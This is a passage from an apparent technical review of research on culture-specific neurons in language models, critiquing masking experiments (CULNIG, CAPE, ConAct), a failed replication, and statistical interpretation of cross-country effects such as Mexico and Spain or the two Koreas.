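| USA | UK | 5.67 | 8.06 | 2.4 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.83 | 6.11 | 2.3 |
| UK | Northern Nigeria | 9.67 | 9.29 | −0.4 |
| China | South Korea | 10.83 | 9.92 | −0.9 |

The effect of Mexico's neurons on Spain, which is Yamamoto and colleagues' main example, shrinks to 2.3 places. China's neurons have about the same effect on Spain, though the two countries have no obvious tie. The baseline may be slightly too high, however, because it includes the United Kingdom's neurons, which Spain may share. Without them, the effect of Mexico's neurons is 2.9 places.

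North Korea's rank of 6.50 for South Korea's neurons is over five places better than its usual rank, which is near the bottom. Given that difference, the two Koreas look much more closely linked than they do from the rank alone.

Overall, the correction strengthens the case for sharing. Of the 120 pairs of a target and another place, 12 have a difference above 3, and nine of those are fairly obviously tied by region, language or history. The other three are Iran's neurons and Northern Nigeria, China's neurons and Iran, and the United Kingdom's neurons and Algeria. The seven pairs that had a high rank but no obvious tie, all involving Spain, Indonesia or West Java, now fall below 3.

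A single difference is still weak evidence. If the ranks were random, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so about seven of the 120 pairs should exceed 3 by chance. Averages over groups of pairs are more reliable. The differences average zero over all 120 pairs by construction. They average 3.6 over the five pairs that share a language (Mexico and Spain in both directions, the United Kingdom and the United States in both directions, and South Korea's neurons with North Korea), but only 0.8 over the 34 pairs on the same continent.

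Northern Nigeria is an exception to the result for language. Yamamoto and colleagues count Nigeria as English-speaking, but Northern Nigeria ranks slightly worse than usual for the United Kingdom's neurons and almost two places worse for those of the United States. Including these two pairs lowers the language average to 2.2. An official language may be a poor guide to shared customs. English is Nigeria's official language, but many people in the north speak Hausa in daily life, and BLEnD uses Hausa for its local-language questions there.

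### A definition that allows sharing

CULNIG's loose z-score threshold lets a neuron count as specific to both Mexico and Spain, so some effect on other cultures is built into the method.

The loose threshold explains why masking has side effects at all, but not why they fall more on related cultures than on others. When CULNIG selects neurons for Iran, its filter treats Azerbaijan and Greece the same. The threshold is a good reason to doubt that the neurons are "specific", but a weaker reason to doubt that related cultures share neurons.

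Methods that define culture neurons differently can give different results. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) reported that masking neurons identified with CAPE, their activity-based method, had minimal effects on other cultures.

One test would be to raise the threshold until no neuron could count as specific to both countries. If Spain's extra loss disappeared as the threshold rose while Mexico's loss remained, the neurons shared by the two sets would probably be the cause. If Spain's extra loss also remained, questions about Spain would depend on neurons that count as specific to Mexico alone.

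### The same culture, or the same answers?

West Java is part of Indonesia, so this pair is most useful as a check on the method. If masking Indonesia's neurons had not affected West Java, there would be little reason to trust the results for the other pairs. The pair also gives a rough upper limit, since even for two "cultures" that largely coincide, the result differs from the baseline by only 6.5 places. By comparison, the difference of 5.2 places for North and South Korea is large.

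For separate countries, masking may have related effects because the countries share correct answers. The three pairs whose human answers overlap most in BLEnD, including Spain and Mexico, all show effects in the masking experiments. A neuron that raises the probability of "Christmas" as the main family holiday would help the model with every country where that is the right answer. Masking it would make the model worse at questions about both Spain and Mexico, even if nothing in the model connected the two countries.

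An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 40 percent of the questions about Spain have the same answer as the matching questions about Mexico. If masking Mexico's neurons costs 10 points on these questions and nothing on the rest, Spain loses

$$0.40 \times 10 + 0.60 \times 0 = 4 \text{ points}$$

One could reasonably call this sharing, since the model uses the same neurons for both countries. But it would mean only that the model stores some customs once and uses them wherever they apply, not that it stores "Hispanic culture" as a unit.

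Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the model on questions that the two countries answer differently. If the neurons only supply answers that the two countries share, masking Mexico's neurons should leave Spain's score on these questions unchanged. It might raise the score when the Mexican answer is one of the wrong options, because the mask would make the model less likely to choose that option. If the neurons hold something broader about both countries, Spain's score should fall too. BLEnD includes each country's answers, so researchers could find these questions without collecting new ones.

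Such a test matters most for the Koreas. If the six models confuse North Korea with South Korea, as GPT-4 often did, South Korea's neurons would help them answer questions about the North whenever both countries have the same answer. The two cultures would then share neurons partly because the models have too little information about North Korea to distinguish it from the South.

### How large are the drops?

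Judging the drops themselves, rather than their ranks, also requires confidence intervals. The test questions number 10,331, or about 646 per place. Suppose masking Mexico's neurons turns 8 percent of a model's answers about Spain from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right. The score falls by 5 points, and the standard error of that drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 + 0.03 - (0.08 - 0.03)^2}{646}} \approx 0.013$$

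or 1.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 points.

The real interval is probably wider because Yamamoto and colleagues included up to five versions of each question, with the same wording but different answer options. If the results for all five versions always changed together, there would be only about 129 independent questions per place. The standard error would then be 2.9 points, and the interval would run from −0.7 to 10.7.

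So in a single model, a 5-point loss for one country may be indistinguishable from a 3-point loss for another, even if several other countries rank between them. Averaging over six models helps, but they all answered the same questions, so a few unusual questions about Spain could affect its average in all six. Resampling whole questions rather than single versions would give valid confidence intervals, and the researchers could do this with the models' existing answers.

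### Effects in one direction

Masking South Korea's neurons affects China (rank 4.33) much more than masking China's neurons affects South Korea (rank 10.83), which at first seems to be evidence against shared neurons.

The formula for the drop doesn't require the two effects to be equal, however. One effect adds up what South Korea's neurons contribute to China, and the other adds up what China's neurons contribute to South Korea. Every country also starts with the same number of candidate neurons, so if a model has many strong neurons for China, a neuron that helps equally with both countries could be a candidate for South Korea but not for China. Masking South Korea's neurons would then hurt the model's performance on China, while masking China's would leave that neuron active.

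The difference between the two effects may also be due to chance. After the correction, they are 4.4 and −0.9 places, a gap of 5.3. If the ranks were random, one or two of the 28 pairs of target countries should have a gap that large. Iran and Spain have a gap of almost exactly the same size, with no obvious cultural reason for it.

One-way effects are also common when models learn. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied how cultural knowledge moves between languages when a model is trained further on a new one. Knowledge transferred from languages with little training text to English, but little transferred the other way. They suggest that knowledge transfers more easily if it appears more often in the training data, and their analysis of the training texts supports this.

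Factual knowledge also transfers asymmetrically between languages. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), it often transferred less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Asymmetry alone is therefore weak evidence against shared neurons, and it isn't evidence for them either unless there is a reason to expect the asymmetry to run in a particular direction.

### Overlap inside a model

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap directly, without masking anything. They asked Gemma 2, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, 50 BLEnD questions about each of seven countries, in that country's language. They studied learned features rather than single neurons. These features are patterns that a separately trained component extracts from the MLP layers. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "The most famous football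 player in the UK is", and traced the connections between features that led to the model's next word.

To compare two countries, they measured how far these connections overlapped:

$$J = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}$$

Here $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the strengths of connection $e$ for the two countries' questions. Identical paths give 1 and entirely separate ones give 0.

| Countries | Questions in English (US) | in Korean (South) | in Spanish (Spain) | in Chinese |
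|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA and UK | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Spain and Mexico | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| South and North Korea | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Spain and China | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| USA and China | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| UK and Spain | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In English, the three related pairs have the largest overlaps. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that similar languages make a model more likely to reuse its internal paths, and they add that shared cultural traits may contribute.

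But Spain and China overlap almost as much in English as the two Koreas do. The English results split the countries into two groups. Spain, Mexico and China overlap with one another by at least 0.43, and the two Koreas, the United States and the United Kingdom by at least 0.30. No pair across the groups reaches 0.20. Countries in the first group have one-word names, while those in the second have two-word names, if "the UK" counts as two words. In Chinese the groups are different, and the United States overlaps more with China than with the United Kingdom. Much of the overlap therefore probably comes from the form of the sentence or of the country's name.

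Relatedness still seems to have some effect within the groups. In English, Spain overlaps more with Mexico (0.54) than with China (0.43), and the United States overlaps more with the United Kingdom (0.56) than with South Korea (0.37). This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 50 questions and one small model.

The form of the name could also matter in the masking experiments, since the CountryRC filter may not catch every neuron that responds to names. But the form of the name doesn't seem to explain why China's neurons affect Spain, because Mexico also has a one-word name and its rank for China's neurons is only 10.50.

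Cho and colleagues also found that the language of the question mattered far more than the country. When they asked about the same country in two unrelated languages, the overlap was usually between 0.01 and 0.03. The masking results for single countries all come from English questions, so they may apply only to the neurons the model uses to answer questions about Mexico and Spain in English. Answers to Spanish questions could depend on different neurons.

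### Distances between countries

Another kind of evidence comes from how models arrange countries relative to one another. *The Culture Within* used CultureLens, a collection of 9,261 short scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The first two have the same family and size as two of the models in the masking experiments.

For each country, the researchers averaged the model's internal vector at the point where it is about to answer, then subtracted the average over all countries. The distance between two countries $j$ and $k$ is

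$$D_{jk} = 1 - \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

where $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the resulting vectors. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

They compared these distances with the World Values Survey, using 33 survey questions and two summary measures of values for the 43 countries in both sources. Across the 903 pairs of countries, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen. Countries whose people report similar values therefore tend to be closer together inside the models, but the correlations are modest. In Llama and Gemma, the survey accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of distances.

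Neighboring countries often have similar values, so geography alone might explain the correlations. After the researchers removed the effects of distance in kilometers, world region and subregion, the correlations fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. All three were still far above the correlations from shuffled country labels. The researchers had chosen the layers for these tests in advance. Other layers gave higher correlations, up to 0.51 in Llama and 0.53 in Gemma.

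The three models' arrangements of the countries were also largely similar, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.86 over all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries. The models come from different companies, so the arrangement probably reflects how their training texts describe countries. Each model's arrangement matches another model's more closely than it matches people's survey answers.

This makes shared neurons more plausible, because a model's internal vector is largely a sum of what its neurons write into it. In a simplified form that covers only the MLP neurons,

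$$v_j \approx \sum_n c_n(j)\, d_n$$

where $c_n(j)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to country $j$ compared with the average country, and $d_n$ is the neuron's fixed value vector. If the same neurons respond to Mexico and Spain, the two countries' vectors will be similar. But different neurons with similar value vectors would have the same result, so two countries can lie close together without sharing a single neuron. The distances also describe the model's state rather than what its answers depend on, and they come from questions about etiquette, where masking single countries' neurons showed no clear pattern.

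*Clash of Languages* (2026) found a less orderly cultural pattern in models. It grouped languages by what models treat as politically neutral in each one, then compared the groups with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations, such as Western, Islamic and Sinic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the median agreement was 0.03 over 330 ways of doing the analysis, and the highest was 0.26.

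Huntington's blocs are broad and disputed, so a mismatch with them is weak evidence about Mexico and Spain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models group everything by culture. They may group countries one way for etiquette or everyday customs and quite differently for politics.

### Evidence from training

If related cultures share neurons, training a model on one culture should also change how it handles the other. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns languages rather than cultures.

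*An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* (2026) trained models to recognize positive and negative opinions, then tested them in other languages. Across more than 300 runs, greater cultural distance between the languages predicted worse results, even after a statistical model separated its effect from those of other factors.

*MET* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for moral reasoning, that similarity between languages drives transfer from one to the other and cultural similarity does not. Training on Korean or Hindi improved results in the other language by 2.1 points. Both languages put the verb at the end, but the two cultures are not especially close. Chinese and Korean cultures share a Confucian tradition, yet training on Chinese improved Korean by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered Chinese by 0.4. If anything, this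 small difference in favor of training on Chinese is the reverse of the masking results, in which South Korea's neurons mattered for China.

In the masking experiments, a shared language seemed to matter even though all the questions were in English. Language skills can't explain that link, so it must come from something else, such as similar customs or texts that mention both countries.

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested two models on everyday life in Arab countries after giving them twelve examples from each of two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua, and examples from the United States. On multiple-choice questions, the Indonesian and American examples could help about as much as examples from the Arab world. When the models had to complete a text themselves, examples from closer cultures helped most.

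BLEnD's test questions were multiple choice. If almost any cultural example can improve a model's choice among fixed options, masking almost any country's neurons may also worsen that choice. Repeating the masking experiments with short-answer questions could therefore show the differences between related and unrelated cultures more clearly.

### Counting the shared neurons

The most direct test is to count the neurons that two countries' sets share. CULNIG already produces the lists, so this wouldn't require running the models again. Yamamoto and colleagues report that the top Iran-specific neuron in gemma-3-12b-it also scores high on questions about Azerbaijan, but we can't tell from one neuron how common this is.

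*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) counted the neurons that languages share. In SeaLLMs3, a 7-billion-parameter model, Indonesian and Malay overlapped strongly. French, Italian and Portuguese also shared neurons, as did Chinese and Japanese. But so did Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which come from different parts of the world. The paper suggests that the neurons these three share may be more general. A count for cultures could have the same problem, so it should compare related pairs with many unrelated ones.

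In gemma-3-12b-it, Mexico has 2,756 specific neurons and Spain has 2,655. If both sets were random draws from the model's 1,130,496 neurons, they would be expected to share

$$\frac{2{,}756 \times 2{,}655}{1{,}130{,}496} \approx 6.5$$

neurons. Almost any real pair should exceed this, because culture-specific neurons are concentrated in the same layers and have passed the same filters. An overlap of 500 neurons would look enormous next to 6.5, but it would mean little if Mexico and South Korea also shared 500.

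A large overlap still wouldn't show that the shared neurons cause the effect on Spain. To test this, researchers could split Mexico's set into the neurons that also belong to Spain's set and the rest, then mask each part separately. Yamamoto and colleagues have done this for the neurons they found with BLEnD and NormAd. If masking the shared part lowered Spain's score and masking an equally large sample of the rest did not, the two countries would share neurons in a fairly strong sense. If masking that sample lowered Spain's score just as much, the effect wouldn't depend on whether the neurons belonged to both sets.

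## Do other methods find the same two kinds of neuron?

Two other searches for culture neurons, one in language models and one in models that also take images, found neurons that matter mainly for a single culture. Neither could have found culture-general neurons, because both methods favor neurons that respond more to some cultures than to others.

### How CAPE works

CAPE (culture activation probability entropy), which Namazifard and Galke developed, adapts the method that Tang and colleagues had used for languages. The researchers run texts from several cultures through a model and record how often each MLP neuron is active, meaning that its value is above zero. Let $q_m$ be the share of tokens in the texts of culture $m$ at which a neuron is active. CAPE converts these shares into fractions that add up to 1 and then calculates their entropy:

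$$q'_m = \frac{q_m}{\sum_k q_k} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_m q'_m \ln q'_m$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the neuron is active for only one culture, and it grows as the neuron's activity spreads more evenly across cultures. Suppose a neuron is active on 30 percent of the tokens in Danish texts and 1 percent of those in texts from each of five other cultures. Its fractions are 0.86 for Danish and 0.03 for each of the others, and its entropy is 0.64. Namazifard and Galke keep the 1 percent of MLP neurons with the lowest entropy.

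Many of these neurons might just respond to the Danish language, so Namazifard and Galke also looked for language neurons by applying Tang and colleagues' original method to Wikipedia articles, using 100 million tokens per language. They removed each language's neurons from the set for the matching culture and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

The cultural texts come from MUREL, which Namazifard and Galke assembled from 69 public datasets. It has 85.2 million tokens and covers six cultures, each with its own language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. All English-speaking countries therefore count as one culture. The texts include proverbs, idioms, poems, fairy tales, slang and dialect. Survey questions appear as statements, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life").

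Namazifard and Galke tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were pure, and most were in the upper layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search seems to have covered only part of the MLP layers. Namazifard and Galke list 100,352 neurons for this model (28 layers times 3,584, the length of the vector passed between layers), but its MLP layers have about 530,000.

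To see what the neurons do, they masked each culture's set and measured the model's perplexity on new MUREL texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the tokens of the text. If the model predicts each one with a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. If masking lowers those probabilities to one twentieth, the perplexity rises to 20.

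Masking a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's own texts and barely changed it on other cultures' texts. The pure neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the effect, and masking the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. No neuron was in the pure sets of all six cultures.

### Three disagreements with CULNIG

| | CULNIG | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Culture-general neurons | 4,268 to 14,273 per model | none |
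| Main location | shallow to middle layers | upper layers |
| Effect on other cultures | often strongest on related ones | very small |
| Material for finding neurons | English questions about 16 places | texts in six languages |
| Main test | correct answers | perplexity |

The first disagreement comes almost entirely from CAPE's selection rule. If a neuron is equally active for all six cultures, each fraction is 1/6 and the entropy is

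$$-6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \ln \tfrac{1}{6} = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$$

which is the highest possible value. CAPE keeps the neurons with the lowest values, so it never selects such a neuron. Even a neuron that is active at every token for two of the cultures and at half the tokens for the other four has an entropy of 1.73. Namazifard and Galke take the absence of shared neurons as a sign that cultural representations are "highly specific", but their method could hardly have given any other result.

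CULNIG has the opposite bias, because its fixed cutoffs yield a culture-general set for any model, even if the neurons in it have nothing to do with culture. The evidence that these neurons are related to culture comes from masking them.

A fairer search based on activity would compare how often each neuron is active on MUREL texts and on Wikipedia articles in the same language. Neurons that are active much more often on the cultural texts in all six languages would be candidates for culture-general neurons, and researchers could then mask them. Nobody seems to have tried this, though the texts are available. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) reports mechanisms for adapting answers to a culture that work across languages and tasks, which makes it more plausible that models have something culture-general.

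The small effects on other cultures also follow partly from how the neurons are selected. If a neuron is almost never active on Persian texts, setting it to zero changes almost nothing there. CAPE also favors neurons that are active for one culture over those active for two. A neuron that is equally active for Danish and German and never for the other four cultures has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so it ranks below the mainly Danish neuron above, which has an entropy of 0.64.

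No two cultures in MUREL share a language, and the closest pair is probably Danish and German. Namazifard and Galke therefore could not look for neurons shared by a pair like Mexico and Spain.

The disagreement about layers is harder to explain away. Yamamoto and colleagues cite research suggesting that models process multilingual text in three stages. The early layers convert it into a form that the languages share, the middle layers work with its meaning, and the upper layers turn the result into a particular language. If so, CAPE's neurons in the upper layers may mostly respond to the words and spelling of the culture's language. They would then matter much more for perplexity on, say, a Danish text, where the model has to predict every word ending, than for an English question that it answers with a single letter.

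Another possible reason is that CAPE gives every token the same weight. Averaging CULNIG's scores over tokens also selected neurons mainly in the very shallow and very deep layers. Where a method finds neurons may therefore depend more on how it combines tokens than on whether it uses gradients or activity.

Counting all tokens also favors language neurons. Nearly every token of a Danish text is recognizably Danish, but only a few may concern a topic like Danish Christmas food. Tang and colleagues' method requires a neuron to be active fairly often in at least one language, and CAPE appears to follow that method. A neuron that responded only to Danish Christmas food might be active at one token in 500, so it could fail this requirement despite its very low entropy.

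### The attempted replication

Yamamoto and colleagues ran CAPE on gemma-3-12b-it, following the code that Namazifard and Galke had published. They got these numbers of neurons:

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
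| Pure, as a share of culture neurons | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude from the small numbers for Danish and German that CAPE failed to separate culture from language. But overall, 51 percent of the culture neurons (3,731 of 7,373) are pure, fairly close to the original average of 56.7 percent. However, two-thirds of the pure neurons are Chinese. The original study also found more culture neurons for Danish than for English, but here Danish has the fewest.

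The stronger evidence against CAPE comes from masking. As in the original study, masking a culture's full set of neurons raised perplexity most on texts from that culture. But masking only the pure neurons had little effect on any texts, whereas in the original study they accounted for about three-quarters of the effect. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of CAPE's culture neurons are language neurons.

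Masking the language neurons, the culture neurons or the pure culture neurons made no significant difference to the model's scores on questions from BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd about cultures that are also in MUREL.

For Danish and German, this may be because the pure sets are tiny. Masking 60 of 737,280 neurons would probably do little with any method. But the pure Chinese set is almost as large as the China-specific set that CULNIG found in the same model (2,462 neurons compared with 2,667), so size doesn't explain why masking it had no clear effect.

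The questions were all in English, and masking affected perplexity least on English texts. Neurons that help a model read or write Chinese would probably matter little for an English question about China. But if the pure Chinese neurons held knowledge of China that the model uses in every language, masking them should have lowered the scores. They could still hold cultural knowledge that the model uses only in Chinese, which English questions can't test.

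The replication wasn't exact. Namazifard and Galke used gemma-3-12b-pt, which has not been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions and answer questions). Yamamoto and colleagues used the tuned version to match their other experiments, and they mention that settings such as the length of the text passages may also have differed. Running the same code on the untuned model would show whether the tuning matters.

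Namazifard and Galke do not seem to have published a separate reply. The abstract of the December 2025 conference version doesn't mention the replication, but it is a little more cautious than the earlier abstract. It describes culture neurons as modifiable "largely independently" of language neurons and of other cultures' neurons, where the earlier one had just "independently".

### Why language and culture are hard to separate

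CAPE's subtraction works only if the neurons it identifies from Wikipedia text handle language and nothing else. But Danish Wikipedia probably has many articles about Danish towns, politicians and holidays, so some of the neurons that CAPE removes as Danish "language" neurons may hold knowledge about Denmark.

The subtraction can also fail to remove some language neurons, because MUREL contains slang, dialect and poetry, which are rare on Wikipedia. For example, a neuron that responds to the grammar of classical Chinese poems might be inactive on Chinese Wikipedia and so count as a pure culture neuron. One MUREL source consists of such poems, which might help explain why the pure Chinese set is so large.

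Even the language neurons may represent a language's script more than the language itself. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied Tang and colleagues' method to sentences in their normal script and to the same sentences in Latin letters. The Chinese for "I like tea" is 我喜欢茶 in characters and "wǒ xǐhuan chá" in Latin letters. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, generally less than 30 percent of the neurons found for either version of a language were found for both. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

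Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the set of neurons much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap with the original set was often above 70 percent. The neurons therefore seem to depend much more on what the text looks like than on its grammar.

This suggests a test for CAPE. Researchers could rewrite the Chinese texts in MUREL in Latin letters and check whether the pure Chinese neurons are still active. A neuron that responds to Chinese customs should be active for both versions if the model understands both, while one that responds to Chinese characters should be active only for the original.

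How well models answer questions about a culture also depends on the language of the questions. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models BLEnD questions in different languages. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. They scored about 1 point lower on questions about Iran in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attributed to models that had little or no training in Persian.

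They give these scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic:

| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching to Chinese lowers the model's score by 1 point on the United States but raises it by 6 points on China. The effect of language therefore depends on the culture, so subtracting the effect of one doesn't isolate the effect of the other.

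But some of the gain may come from the scoring. Chinese respondents gave the reference answers for China in Chinese, and the English test uses translations of them. A dish's name can have several English translations, so a model could answer correctly in English without matching the reference.

Ying and colleagues also looked at the neurons that were most active while two of the models wrote their answers. For each question, they calculated what share of the neurons active for the Chinese answer were not active for the English one:

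$$p = \frac{|N_{\text{Chinese}} \setminus N_{\text{English}}|}{|N_{\text{Chinese}}|}$$

In both models, this share was higher for questions about China than for questions about the United States. It was generally higher for a language's own culture when the model did better in that language, and lower when it did not. Spanish was an exception, perhaps because it is similar to English. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some neurons respond to the combination of a language and its culture. CAPE would have to assign such a neuron to either the language or the culture.

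The four kinds of question in the table would make a good test of CAPE's pure Chinese neurons. If these neurons serve the Chinese language, masking them should lower both scores in the bottom row. If they hold knowledge of China that the model uses in any language, masking them should lower both scores in the right-hand column. If they respond only to the combination, masking them should lower only the score for questions in Chinese about China. Ying and colleagues have already built the question sets.

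### Active neurons and important neurons

A neuron can be very active on Danish texts without affecting the model's output. For languages, *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared neurons chosen by activity with neurons chosen by relevance, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output. The CRANE method selects neurons whose relevance for one language is concentrated in a few very high values. Le and Li used Llama-2-7B and three four-option multiple-choice tests, each in a different language.

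| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| random, same number | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by activity | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by relevance | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

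Masking the neurons chosen by activity had even less effect than masking random ones. This conflicts with the results of Tang and colleagues, who chose neurons the same way and found clear losses. Masking the Vietnamese neurons chosen by relevance lowered the Vietnamese score to chance, but it also cut the model's margin over chance in English by about half.

Le and Li conclude that neurons can favor one language without being exclusive to it. This conclusion fits the Vietnamese results better than the Chinese ones. Masking the Chinese neurons chosen by relevance lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6, less than random masking did.

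The Vietnamese results resemble the disagreement between CAPE and CULNIG. Neurons chosen by activity have small effects and so hardly affect anything else, while those chosen by their contribution have larger effects, including on other languages or cultures. If this holds generally, some of the dispute over related cultures comes from the choice of method, but the evidence covers only three languages and one family of models.

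Le and Li's results also bear on whether instruction tuning could explain the failed replication. In the tuned model, they masked the neurons they had found in the base model. Masking the Vietnamese neurons still lowered the Vietnamese score by 12 points, compared with 15 in the base model, but masking the English neurons lowered the English score by only 3 points, compared with 11. Tuning can evidently change what some neurons do while leaving others much as they were.

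### Models that also take images

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text as input. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) searched three such models for culture neurons. They used CVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries. One picture shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame seeds and unrefined sugar.

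Zhao and colleagues used the English version of every question, so differences in language can't explain their results, except perhaps through text in the pictures, such as shop signs. They divided the questions into 25 cultural groups, most of which were one country with one language. Questions from seven Spanish-speaking countries, including Mexico and Spain, formed a single group. They used half of the questions to find neurons and the other half to test them.

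Their own method, ConAct (contrastive activation margin), starts from the share of tokens at which a neuron is active for each culture, as CAPE does. It then subtracts the second-highest share from the highest:

$$s = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

ConAct counts a neuron only for the culture where it is active at the highest share of tokens. Suppose one neuron is active at 40 percent of tokens for Kenya, 38 percent for Rwanda and 5 percent for every other culture. It scores 0.02, the difference between the two highest shares. A neuron that is active at 12 percent for Kenya and 5 percent for every other culture scores 0.07 and ranks higher. ConAct therefore gives low scores to neurons that two cultures share, and a score of zero to neurons that are equally active for all cultures.

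For each culture, Zhao and colleagues masked the top 1 percent of MLP neurons. They compared ConAct with several other methods, including random choice and an entropy method similar to CAPE. The next table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The random sets have no target culture, so each has only one figure.

| Model | Neurons chosen by | Target culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
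| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.5 | −0.6 |
| | entropy | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| | random choice | −0.2 | |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| | entropy | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| | random choice | +1.0 | |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| | entropy | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| | random choice | −0.5 | |

In Qwen and Pangea, the ConAct neurons clearly matter more for their own culture than for others, but the effect is modest. Qwen's accuracy was about 60 percent for a typical group, so a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of its margin over guessing. In LLaVA, the difference between the target and other cultures is less than 1 point. LLaVA has very few neurons whose activity varies strongly between cultures (148, compared with 65,101 in Qwen), so there were few for ConAct to select from.

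The entropy method had almost no selective effect in any of the three models. This is a problem for CAPE because it suggests that low entropy identifies neurons that matter for one group mainly when the groups also differ in language. But it isn't an exact test of CAPE, because Zhao and colleagues first took a larger pool of low-entropy neurons and then chose the most active ones for each culture. Some neurons may be very active for many cultures, so the sets for different cultures could be largely the same. That would explain why masking in LLaVA lowered scores by the same 4.4 points for the target culture and the others.

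The study doesn't establish which layers contain most of these neurons. Zhao and colleagues place them mainly in the middle to late layers in their introduction, but describe clusters in the early to middle layers in their results. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the neurons mostly cluster in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, though ConAct also finds a fair number in later layers. In LLaVA, ConAct selects relatively many neurons from the first seven layers, while another method selects mainly from layers 15 to 24. Both methods used the same activity data, so the location depends partly on the formula used to select the neurons.

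Zhao and colleagues also split the Spanish-speaking group into its seven countries and masked each country's ConAct neurons in Qwen. Masking Mexico's neurons lowered accuracy on Mexico by 6.8 points. Masking one country's neurons often changed 7.5 to 12 percent of the answers about another Spanish-speaking country. In the main experiment, masking one culture's neurons changed an average of 4.3 percent of the answers about other cultures. Among six language groups within India, masking one group's neurons usually changed only 1.5 to 6.8 percent of the answers about another.

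This looks like more sharing among the Spanish-speaking countries than within India, even though all the questions were in English. But each country has only 117 to 181 test questions, and some countries' answers may change easily under any mask, as Spain's seem to do in BLEnD. Masking neurons from unrelated countries and counting how many answers change for each Spanish-speaking country would show how much of the effect comes from the Spanish-speaking countries being related.

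## Do these neurons store cultural facts or tell the model which culture is in play?

A neuron can help a model answer a question about snacks in Mexico in two ways. It may hold part of the answer, such as a link between Mexican children and a particular sweet. Or it may only indicate that the question is about Mexico, which other parts of the model then use to find the answer. Masking either kind of neuron would lower the model's score on Mexico, so the masking results don't show which role a neuron plays.

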